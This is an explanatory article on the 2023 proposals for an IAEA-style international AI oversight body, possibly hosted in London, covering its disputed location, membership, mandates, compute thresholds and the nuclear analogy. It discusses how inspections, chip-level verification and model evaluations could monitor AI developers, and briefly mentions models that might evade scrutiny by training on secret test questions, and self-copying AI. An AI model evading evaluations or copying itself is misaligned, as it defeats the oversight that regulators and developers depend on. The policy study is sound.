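# Proposals in 2023 for an international AI oversight body hosted by one country: the disputes over location, membership and mandate

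## What was proposed in 2023, and by whom

In spring 2023 researchers, company heads and politicians proposed a standing international body to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them wanted to model it on the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has overseen nuclear technology since 1957. At the start of June The Times reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was considering such a body for London. Nobody founded it, but the proposal raised three questions that came up again in later plans of the same kind: where the body would sit, which governments would belong to it, and what it could make anyone do.

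### Frontier AI and the alarm about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In spring 2023 the term covered large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge quantities of text and then write text themselves. The best known powered ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. Microsoft had added this kind of AI to its search engine, Bing, and Google released a rival chatbot, Bard, in March, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023). The UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "the three most advanced frontier AI labs" but did not define "frontier".

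In March 2023, leading AI researchers and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak called for a six-month pause on AI experiments. They wrote that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", a passage quoted in Watson's *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. A parliamentarian asked the Foreign Office whether it would work towards such a pause with partners on the UN Security Council. In an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government replied that the signatories had not addressed Britain in particular, but agreed that AI risk called for a collaborative approach with other countries.

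Around the end of May, dozens of experts, including the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a warning that likened the danger from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. On 5 June, Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser on AI, told a television interviewer that the technology could produce new recipes for bioweapons or large cyberattacks, and that within two years these could "kill many humans".

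Sunak sorted the risks of AI into four groups when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other House of Commons committees (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2023). The first was the social and economic upheaval that new technology usually brings. The second was misuse, such as disinformation, deepfakes and the search for weaknesses in computer systems. The third was models that act on the real world through other tools. The fourth was "capability overhangs", abilities that a model may have and that nobody yet understands, where he saw the discussion moving towards existential risk. He treated national security as separate from all four.

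In March 2023, the British government published a policy white paper that divided responsibility for AI among existing regulators, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). The government had decided against a new domestic AI authority, but less than three months later it was reportedly considering a global one.

### Oversight body, seat, host, membership, mandate

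An oversight body is a standing international organization, with staff and a founding agreement, set up to watch over advanced AI. A two-day conference of ministers would not qualify. The term does not specify the body's powers. No such body existed in 2023, but the IAEA is the nuclear counterpart.

An organization's seat is where it has its legal headquarters, and its host country is the state where the seat lies. The IAEA's seat is in Vienna, so its host country is Austria. An organization's membership is the governments that belong to it. The Week, an Indian magazine, reported in June 2023 that the IAEA had 176 member countries, including India. China and Russia are also members. The mandate is the set of tasks and powers that the founding agreement gives the organization. The IAEA monitors the use of nuclear energy, promotes safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear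 material to military use.

These distinctions matter because the headlines of 2023 did not separate them. The phrase "a global AI watchdog in London" specifies the seat and the host country but not the members, and "watchdog" could mean an inspectorate with a right of entry or an office that publishes reports.

### The first calls, April and May

The idea reached a wide public in the third week of April, when The Economist published an article by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist formerly at New York University, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford. The article's central demand, which Marcus later reprinted in *A CERN for AI*, was for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". Governments, large technology companies, non-profit groups, universities and society at large would support the agency, which would find both rules and technical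 solutions to keep AI safe, secure and peaceful.

Marcus and Reuel wanted the agency because they saw hardly any coordination between countries regulating AI. They counted 37 regulations mentioning AI that countries had passed over the previous year, and Italy had gone as far as banning ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* lists the dangers they wanted the agency to address: misinformation, election interference and the design of new toxins. They also wanted it to deal with privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, a much broader remit than the extinction risk that dominated the news six weeks later.

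They offered two precedents: the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and, as a milder example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards for states and advises governments. The first version of the proposal therefore left unsettled how far the new agency would inspect and how far it would advise. Marcus did not want it to replace national regulators. Slides he later presented at the International Monetary Fund listed an agency for each country alongside the international one.

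That month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also predicted that AI would eventually need international treaties. The journalist Robert Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, also pointed to a Financial Times piece from the week before, which raised the possibility of removing the profit motive from some kinds of AI research by handing them to an intergovernmental organization. Unlike an inspectorate, such an organization would do research itself. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where states pay jointly for research that none would do alone. Marcus had proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, originally with medicine in mind. The ideas of a research body and an oversight body were discussed together through 2023, and reports of the British plans later mixed them.

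On 16 May Marcus and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the United States Senate. Altman told Marcus beforehand that he supported an international agency. Marcus recalled replying that Altman should tell the Senate, though he did not expect him to. When Marcus raised the subject in the hearing, Altman said he agreed.

OpenAI set out its own version six days later in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", with powers that included inspection. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. Their agency was narrower than the one proposed in The Economist. It would focus on existential risk and on projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing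 power, and would leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. Companies could begin voluntarily, individual countries could follow, and an international authority would come "eventually". The three did not say where the agency should be based or name any founding members.

### London enters the plan

On the same day, 22 May, Darren Jones, the opposition Labour MP for Bristol North West, suggested that the body could be based in Britain. He had called a short Commons debate on AI strategy, and near the end of his speech he mentioned what OpenAI had just published. "Would it not be great if that organisation was based in Britain?" he asked (Hansard, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*, 2023).

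This was an aside, and it differs from what Jones had proposed to ministers. By his account, he had written to the government at the end of April, asking it to bring together Canada, the United States and, "in so far as it can be achieved", China to work on safely testing the most advanced AI, because the leading companies worked in those countries and in Britain. In the debate he doubted that existing forums could build the shared facilities for such tests or properly monitor start-ups and multinational companies. He welcomed the G7's decision to set up a process on generative AI that year, but did not think it settled the matter.

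Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, replied for the government. He listed forums in which Britain was already active, including the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO and the G7. He also described the March white paper and a new £100 million government taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products such as ChatGPT run. According to Hansard, he said nothing about hosting a new organization and gave no sign that Downing Street already had a London agency in mind.

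Two days later Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The four had discussed "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation". Sunak held that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion, but the statement contains no proposal for an organization.

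The Times report appeared on Saturday 3 June. According to The Week's summary, the ideas "under consideration in Downing Street" included a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA. An unnamed minister told The Times that Britain would be the best place for any new body because many leading companies already had a strong presence there. Plans were at an early stage, but the government might recruit quickly to get the authority running if Sunak went ahead. An unnamed government source said only that the prime minister was "very alive to the need for international alignment" on AI.

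The sources' statements to The Times were weaker than the resulting headline. The minister argued for a location if a body were created. The other source argued for alignment, which states can reach through treaties, common standards or regular meetings. Neither committed the government to founding a body. The idea was, as far as one can tell, a real one inside Downing Street, and someone in government was content for the public to hear of it before Sunak flew to Washington.

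### Washington, 7 and 8 June

On 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit that autumn, the first major international meeting on AI safety, where governments, companies and researchers were to agree on measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. According to the release, he stressed to President Biden the importance of "likeminded allies" and companies working on an international framework. Neither a watchdog nor a research body appears in the release.

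Observers of Sunak's visit described several different plans. In *Sunak Meets with Biden*, Diana Villiers Negroponte of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credited Sunak with a "grand plan" of three parts: a summit in the autumn, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international AI research body under the auspices of CERN. She gave no source for the list. Bloomberg was more careful and wrote that Sunak "harbors hopes" of a watchdog in London. UnHerd (2023), a British opinion site, went further and wrote that the prime minister's office sought to found a "nuclear-style" watchdog and needed Biden's blessing for it. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez Graells (2023) instead saw an attempt to make Britain the hub for AI regulation and to persuade other countries to adopt the British approach. A government can pursue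 that aim without any new organization.

Of the three items on Negroponte's list, the government had announced only the first as its own policy. The claim about the watchdog came from a press report that relied on unnamed officials. The research body has the weakest support, an analyst's statement without a source, although similar ideas were circulating. *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, in Times Higher Education, reported that the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague wanted a British laboratory that would resemble CERN and grow into the "brain" of an international regulator.

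Accounts also differ on how Biden responded. Sanchez Graells, writing on 7 June, thought that Sunak had had limited success. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported a few days later that Biden was looking to Sunak to "lead the effort" on internationally coordinated action against the risks. The two accounts are compatible if "the effort" was the summit. Sunak told broadcasters in the United States that Britain was well placed to take a leading role in a "global architecture for regulation", which could mean an agency, a treaty or a series of meetings.

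### "Geographical home", 12 June

Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference, the following Monday. His office had given reporters the main lines beforehand, and the Press Association, in a story carried by Alliance News, reported that he was positioning Britain, in the reporter's words, "as a potential home of a global regulator". Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said he wanted to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation".

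Sunak's sentence about the "geographical home" belongs to the second of three parts of his AI strategy. The first part was safety research in Britain, with the £100 million taskforce and a promise by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give early or priority access to their models. The second was cooperation among nations and companies. His only announcement in this part was the autumn summit, which he compared to COP, the yearly United Nations conference on climate change, and the sentence came immediately afterwards. The third part was the use of AI in the economy and public services.

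The speech is not clear evidence of a bid to host an agency, though a listener who had read The Times nine days earlier would naturally have heard one. The "home" of regulation could mean an organization's headquarters, the country where the best testing takes place, or the venue where governments first agree on something. COP is an odd comparison for a permanent home, since the conference moves from one country to another. Perhaps Downing Street had not decided what the phrase meant and liked it because it kept an agency possible without promising one.

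Three weeks later, on 4 July, Greg Clark, a Conservative colleague, asked Sunak whether the summit was for like-minded countries or for everyone, like the IAEA. Sunak described "quite early thinking" about bringing together countries that saw the problem in similar ways. He added that "we are a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI" and that such things were "long into the distance". The New Statesman (2023) concluded that his remarks should end any expectation that the summit would greatly change AI regulation, though it confused the IAEA with the International Energy Agency.

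His answer, which put the idea off without rejecting it, is the clearest statement on the London authority by a named member of the government. The suggestion came up again in June 2025, when a parliamentarian asked whether the government, by then Labour, had assessed the merits of an international AI safety agency headquartered in Britain. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with economic growth. A year later, in a House of Lords exchange in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government listed the ways it worked with other countries on AI: bilateral programmes, the summit series, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships among national AI security institutes.

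## What the body would be allowed to do

In 2023 people used the words "watchdog" and "oversight" for at least five different mandates: hosting talks between governments, assessing the science, writing standards, inspecting companies and running a laboratory. These mandates differ in what the staff may demand, from whom, and what happens if they are refused. The "grand plan" that the Wilson Center's analyst attributed to Sunak combined talks, inspection and research.

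### Five mandates

| Mandate | What the body can demand | From whom | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for talks | Attendance and a stated position | Member governments; companies by invitation | An empty chair or a weaker joint statement |
| Scientific panel | Nominations of experts, comments on drafts | Member governments and researchers | A gap in the report |
| Standard-setter | National rules that match an agreed standard, and reports on how they work | Member governments | Criticism, and lost trade if other members make trade depend on the standard |
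| Inspectorate | Records, entry to sites, tests of models and, in the strongest version, a halt to work | Member governments and, through their laws, companies | A finding of non-compliance, then whatever penalties the members have agreed |
| Joint laboratory | Money, staff and equipment | Member governments; companies only by contract | Exclusion from the shared facilities and results |

The G7 is a forum, and so was the summit that Sunak announced in June 2023, which had no permanent staff. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested giving the summits a permanent secretariat that could check between meetings whether companies had kept their promises. This would make the forum a standing organization, but it still could not compel anyone to comply.

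The usual model for a scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, noted that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote its latest assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Governments nominate the experts. For key documents, government representatives go through the text line by line with the scientists, and every change must agree with the underlying scientific report. The procedure is slow, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, a study for the French institute Ifri, accepted that an "IPCC of AI" would be useful, particularly because companies reveal so little about their models. She did not think such a panel would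 lead to a binding treaty, since it would present options rather than directives.

A standard-setter writes rules that others apply, as ICAO does for aviation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already writes technical standards for AI. Control over their wording is valuable because a law may require an AI system to be "robust" but leave a standards committee to decide what a developer must do to comply. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, Huawei employees headed the Irish and Austrian delegations to ISO's committee on AI in 2022, and Microsoft employees headed the British and German ones.

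Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Ho and colleagues put self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, at the mild end. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, goes further and checks whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, somewhat as the IAEA's inspectors enter nuclear sites. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. De Roucy-Rochegonde adds that enforcement depends on a binding treaty with sanctions, and that politicians eager to found institutions tend to forget this.

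CERN is the model for a joint laboratory. In spring 2023 LAION, a German association that promotes open AI research, campaigned for a public facility with about 100,000 accelerators, specialized chips for training AI. Participating states would run it, researchers would need authorization to use it, and all results would become public. De Roucy-Rochegonde liked the prospect of research outside the control of large companies, but she objected that such a laboratory would have no means to oversee or verify what those companies do.

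These five mandates are not the only ones proposed. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts the proposals into seven models, five of which match these mandates fairly closely. The other two are emergency response and the distribution of AI's benefits. Few people would call a body with either role a watchdog, but distributing benefits may matter a good deal to countries that have no frontier AI companies to inspect.

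### OpenAI's inspectorate

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted a strong inspectorate. The authority proposed in their OpenAI post could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems complied with safety standards, limit how far companies deployed them and set the level of security around them.

Developers would owe the authority nothing until they crossed a threshold of capability or compute (the computation used to train a model), after which they would have to accept audits and tests. The three men gave no figure for the threshold. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would "go a long way" towards making the idea workable.

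OpenAI's May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" proposed a threshold for oversight well above the AI of the day. It described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, and said companies and open-source projects should be allowed to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. An authority founded on these terms that month would have had nothing to inspect, and ChatGPT would have been exempt. The post supports reading this either as a sensible focus on the gravest danger or as a company asking for regulation of products it did not yet sell.

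The business news site Quartz reported that Altman had also called for an agency to license the development of large-scale models. Licensing demands more of developers than inspection does, because they need permission before they start work, while an inspection may come after work has begun.

The post describes two other ways to coordinate the leading companies. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, perhaps in a laboratory on the scale of CERN. Or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by the new organization. A rate limit would restrain even a company whose models had passed every safety test. It would also require a measure of capability precise enough to show a year's growth, which the three men did not suggest.

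They did not specify a penalty for companies that refused inspections or governments that never joined. Elsewhere in the post, they argued against trying to stop superintelligence because this would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. But an authority with power over every project above a threshold would need at least some of the same surveillance to find hidden projects.

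### Sentinel, a laboratory that would grow into a regulator

In June 2023, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a British national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would start with research and leave enforcement for later. Its staff would test the most capable current models, develop ways to interpret and control them, and look for kinds of AI that are easier to understand than large language models. They would study the frontier of AI without trying to advance it. They might also assess whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown.

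Part of the body's job would be to work out which tests to use. Some would have to stay secret, because developers might otherwise train future models on the questions, which could help those models evade scrutiny.

Blair and Hague's proposed laboratory, Sentinel, was to become the "brain" of an international regulator that would operate much like the IAEA. At first the laboratory would concentrate on good practice in the leading companies. Within five years it was to "form the international regulatory function across the AI ecosystem". Britain would start alone, without waiting for its allies to agree, and invite them to join. To indicate the cost, Blair and Hague cited DeepMind, which had spent roughly £1 billion a year, about ten times what the government had given its taskforce. They thought Britain should not fund the laboratory at all if it would be too small to matter.

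Companies could begin by pledging to give the laboratory the code and other details of their models. If the approach won international support, the law could require them to do so, and international legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Blair and Hague also suggested that companies should have to run Sentinel's evaluations before supplying participating governments with models above a capability threshold. This is probably the most practical idea in the plan, because a government can set conditions on its own purchases without a treaty. A company that refused would lose public contracts but could still sell to other customers.

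They proposed keeping diplomacy separate from the laboratory's work. Britain would seek a loose declaration of principles with all countries, including China, and would separately push for a UN framework on the most urgent limits. For example, they wanted governments to consider banning AI that copies itself without human help and the use of AI to create biological weapons.

Sajid Javid, a former chancellor and home secretary, had also argued for both a regulator and a research body. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* reports that he considered the CERN and IAEA models complementary. He thought a body like CERN would provide a "very controlled environment" for development, but that "you need a regulator and also ethical research backed by western governments".

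Javid's proposed regulator was milder than the comparison with the IAEA implies. In an article for The Sunday Times on 4 June, Javid (2023) called for an "IAEA-esque framework of principles, responsibilities and communication". Developers would face greater expectations to evaluate risks, share data and spend more on safety. An ethical framework would include labels on material made by AI, and a global fund would direct investment towards humanitarian goals. Javid did not mention inspectors, and the powers he described are those of a forum that also sets some standards.

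### The four institutions of Ho and colleagues

In July 2023 Ho and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities listed eight functions that an international body might perform, from safety research to the control of chips and data, and divided them among four possible institutions. They did not claim that this grouping was the best, and they left open whether existing organizations could do the work.

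The Commission on Frontier AI proposed by Ho and colleagues is a scientific panel. Its experts would establish what is known about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI so that governments could prepare before harm occurred. Its main handicap is that, unlike the large and mature field the IPCC summarizes, advanced AI had little research to summarize in 2023, and experts disagreed about it. This would make political pressure harder to resist. Wide representation would make the commission more legitimate but could make a meaningful consensus harder to reach. Ho and colleagues concluded that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

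The Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to what most people meant by a watchdog. It would set safety standards, help states apply them and "possibly" monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues were much more cautious about monitoring than OpenAI's post was, even though one of them worked at OpenAI and another was a contractor there. They expected three difficulties. International standards take a long time to write, while frontier AI changes fast. States need a reason to join, and some will fear that rivals would cheat or that inspectors would steal their secrets. And because billions of people already use AI, the organization would have trouble deciding which systems to exempt.

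The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to societies that the market serves badly. Its model is Gavi, a partnership of governments and companies that supplies vaccines to poor countries. Access to its technology could also reward states that accept safety rules. This gives countries without AI companies a reason to join, which plans for a body that only inspects do not offer. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help much where people also lack infrastructure and training. They also saw a danger if the Collaborative succeeded, because a system capable enough to defend a country against harmful AI could also be misused.

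The AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory like CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, with large computing resources and agreements that give its researchers access to company models. Companies would have reason to hesitate, because a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights (its learned numbers) or clone the model by collecting its outputs. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can do the most good. Ho and colleagues suggested partial remedies for both problems. Researchers could hold posts at a company and the project at the same time. Much testing needs only the access that a paying customer has. Research into a model's inner workings needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model.

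### One refusal under five mandates

If a company in a member state trained a model above the compute threshold and declined to share it with anyone outside, only one of the five bodies could act against the company itself.

A forum can put a company's refusal to cooperate on its agenda. Other governments can then ask the company's government to step in, though that government can reply that the matter is domestic. The pressure is greater if the company has made a public promise. At the British summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI had agreed to "deepen access" to their frontier models. Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. A company that broke such a promise would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

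A scientific panel has no right to ask a company for its model. The panel works from published research, so it would have to leave the model out of its report or write that nobody independent had examined it. That statement might alarm governments enough to make them act, but it might also appear long after the company had released the model.

A standard-setting body would work through national governments. If the agreed standard required every member to give its national regulator access to models above the threshold, the body's staff could report a member that had not done so and help it draft the necessary law. If the government still did nothing, other members could restrict imports of the country's AI. Ho and colleagues compare this to states closing their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO approval. If the government did pass the law and its regulator fined a company for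 breaking it, the international body's job would be done, even if no one abroad ever saw the company's model.

An inspectorate can do the most, but only if much has been set up beforehand. It first has to know that a training run happened. Belfield would have developers announce large runs in advance. To catch those who do not, he cites a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The test shows only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing, so auditors could prove that the company had carried out an enormous computation without knowing what the model can do. To learn that, they need the model, which the company is withholding.

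Under OpenAI's proposal, the inspectorate could then restrict deployment. In practice, the company's own government would have to enforce the restriction. In case that government sides with the company, Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members would stop exporting the most advanced AI chips to states that fail to comply. He expects the threat to work because these chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile, and because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies worldwide. The sanction would hamper the company's next model, but the model that started the dispute would already exist.

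A joint laboratory can only bargain for access to a company's model, by offering computing time, data or skilled staff. If the company is not interested, the laboratory's researchers can study other models, or test the company's model as customers once it is on sale. Sentinel would have had another means of pressure if the participating governments had made its evaluations a condition of their purchases.

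### Researchers who also police

Blair, Hague and Javid all wanted one organization to do both research and regulation, which creates a conflict of interest. A laboratory depends on companies for models, data and often staff, while a regulator must be willing to punish them. The researchers may treat a company leniently to keep their access, or the company may hide from them anything the inspectors could use against it. The design of Sentinel adds to this conflict, because Blair and Hague suggested that the head of a frontier company's laboratory might lead it.

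Blair and Hague argued that "regulation is research; research is regulation". Nobody could yet derive a model's behaviour from laws and theories, they said, and people kept discovering new abilities in existing models. A regulator without researchers would not know what to look for, and would have to take advice from the companies, which had most of the expertise but also a conflict of interest. A strong public laboratory would provide the government with advisers who had no stake in the outcome.

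The argument that the regulator needs researchers inside it or close to it is convincing, but it does not follow that the people who negotiate access to a model should also decide on penalties. Blair and Hague seem to have been undecided about this. They recommended a British regulator "in tandem with Sentinel", which suggests two organizations, but elsewhere expected Sentinel itself to take on regulation.

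Britain soon had a national AI safety institute that combined testing with research. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that the institute "does not just evaluate; it also leads on research", according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. It could not license or stop a model, so its staff did not have to punish a company whose next model they hoped to test. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how Sentinel would have handled that conflict.

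### Tests that could support a licence

Licensing frontier AI models requires a test that can tell dangerous models from safe ones, and in 2023 nobody had one. Without it, an agency would have had to refuse licences arbitrarily or grant them to everyone. Blair and Hague acknowledged the lack of tests by making the search for the right evaluations part of Sentinel's mission.

The objection is strong against licensing but weaker against the rest of an inspectorate's work. Inspectors don't need a pass mark to demand advance notice of a training run, records of a company's own tests, and proof that the weights are hard to steal. Belfield also borrows the "safety case" from nuclear power, where the operator must make a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. This moves the burden of proof to the developer, although the regulator still needs to know enough to recognize a bad argument.

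Belfield's broader reply was to build the agency in stages. National institutes would first test models, then share methods and data with one another. Governments would next use their summits to agree on common safeguards. Compliance monitoring would follow, starting with simple checks on whether companies had published what they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last. He thought the process might take years or decades. On this plan, the lack of good tests is a reason to begin testing, since the results would also show governments how large the risks are. Like the IAEA, his agency would have two tasks, spreading the benefits of the technology and guarding against its dangers.

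Some of this has happened. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, the institutes and standards bodies were still working out the technical details of their tests, and he expected evaluations to begin in earnest with the models of 2024 and 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), a review of treaty proposals, listed institutes or similar bodies in the United States, Japan, the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore, in addition to Britain's. The review treats scientific consensus, standards, auditing and the verification of compliance as separate processes, and they have progressed unevenly. Governments now have staff who can examine a frontier model, which they lacked when OpenAI published its post.

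Governments have been slower to agree on what should follow from a bad result. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from a model would be severe. In February 2025 de Roucy-Rochegonde still found the agreed principles too general to apply without further technical work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (October 2025) includes the lack of international consensus on AI risks among the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", along with the IAEA's own difficulties with enforcement. The British government's 2026 list of its international work on AI includes no body that could grant or refuse a licence. The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023 because governments can now get a model tested, but they do not appear to have agreed on a result that should keep it off the market.

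### A threshold that ages

The amount of computation used to train a model is a stand-in for how dangerous it is. Belfield acknowledges that regulating a model by what it can do would be more direct, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release, whereas they know the amount of computation before they start. By his account, governments had settled on roughly 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, as the level for extra scrutiny. He put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that level.

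One way a fixed compute threshold goes out of date is that the largest models outgrow it. Blair and Hague estimated that the computation behind leading models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, developers would go from GPT-4's level to the threshold of 10^26 operations in about fourteen months. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, two thousand times the threshold, was possible by 2030. By then, a rule meant for a handful of exceptional projects would also cover many ordinary ones.

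Dangerous abilities also become cheaper to develop. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, another developer could match a $100 million model for $10 million two years later and for $1 million after four. Part of the saving comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations, so a threshold based on operations would still cover the model. The rest comes from better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations. With enough of that progress, a model with the abilities that first worried regulators would fall below the threshold.

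These two changes call for opposite adjustments to the threshold. Belfield wants it to rise over time, so that it affects only the few companies at the frontier and spares everyone else the paperwork. That accounts for the growth of the largest models, but it exempts more and more models that would once have counted as dangerous. Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but also a growing number of small developers that an international agency could hardly inspect. Belfield acknowledges that his choice assumes progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computation. He would find his proposals much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

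A compute threshold is easier to defend if it is used only to determine who must report and submit to tests, with everything else depending on the test results. An outdated threshold would then do limited damage, because some companies would file needless reports and some models would miss initial scrutiny. OpenAI's alternative, a threshold based on capability, would not become outdated in the same way, but the agency would need reliable tests to tell which developers had crossed it.

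## How the nuclear agency works, and where the comparison fails

The IAEA has narrower powers than its admirers in the 2023 AI debate implied. The rules that let its inspectors search properly for hidden nuclear work came forty years after the agency was founded.

### A broker of nuclear material

The IAEA was created after a more ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan, had failed. The United States presented the plan to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international organization control of the raw materials of nuclear energy and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Sophia Hatz, who reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports several explanations for the plan's failure, including early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. One of those works concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a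 way to make American dominance permanent.

The IAEA, the agency that governments agreed on a decade later, had no monopoly. Its founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and came into force in July 1957. Under the Statute, the IAEA is "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it provides does not serve any military purpose.

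The founders expected the agency to act as a broker for nuclear material and, to some extent, as a bank. Members would make uranium and plutonium available, and the agency would store the material or pass it on to research and power projects under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the agency detects the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" that they needed, and to the people who handled the material. But these rights covered only the agency's own projects and whatever else a state asked it to check, so a country that built a reactor with its own uranium and sought neither help nor inspection from the agency did not have to admit inspectors.

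Promoting nuclear energy and policing it can conflict, because an agency that wants the technology to spread has a motive to judge the states it helps favorably. In the agency's original design, though, policing depended on promotion, because its main leverage over a state was the ability to withdraw help. An AI agency that only inspected, like the one in OpenAI's post, would not have that leverage.

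### The Board of Governors and the Security Council

All members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. The Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions about safeguards. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects 22 more for two-year terms, nearly all by regional quota. The Statute as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, had nine places for the most advanced states, and the number has since grown to ten.

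A state designated to the agency's board as one of the "most advanced" in nuclear technology can return every year, while a state that holds a regional seat must normally give it up after one term. The leading nuclear states therefore have nearly permanent seats but no veto, and the board decides most questions by simple majority. The Statute does not define "most advanced". That would be a problem for an AI agency that copied the rule, because the ranking of countries would depend on whether it was based on models, chip manufacture or data centres.

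If inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, they report to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

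All of these penalties take away something the agency or its members provided, so a state that needs nothing from the agency has little to fear from them. The Security Council decides on economic sanctions and military action, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, made IAEA safeguards compulsory for most of the world. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and had to accept the safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help in obtaining it.

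Under the older agreements, the agency checked particular facilities or materials. The model for the new agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities within a state's territory or under its control anywhere. Mining and ore processing are exempt. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, if it tells the agency.

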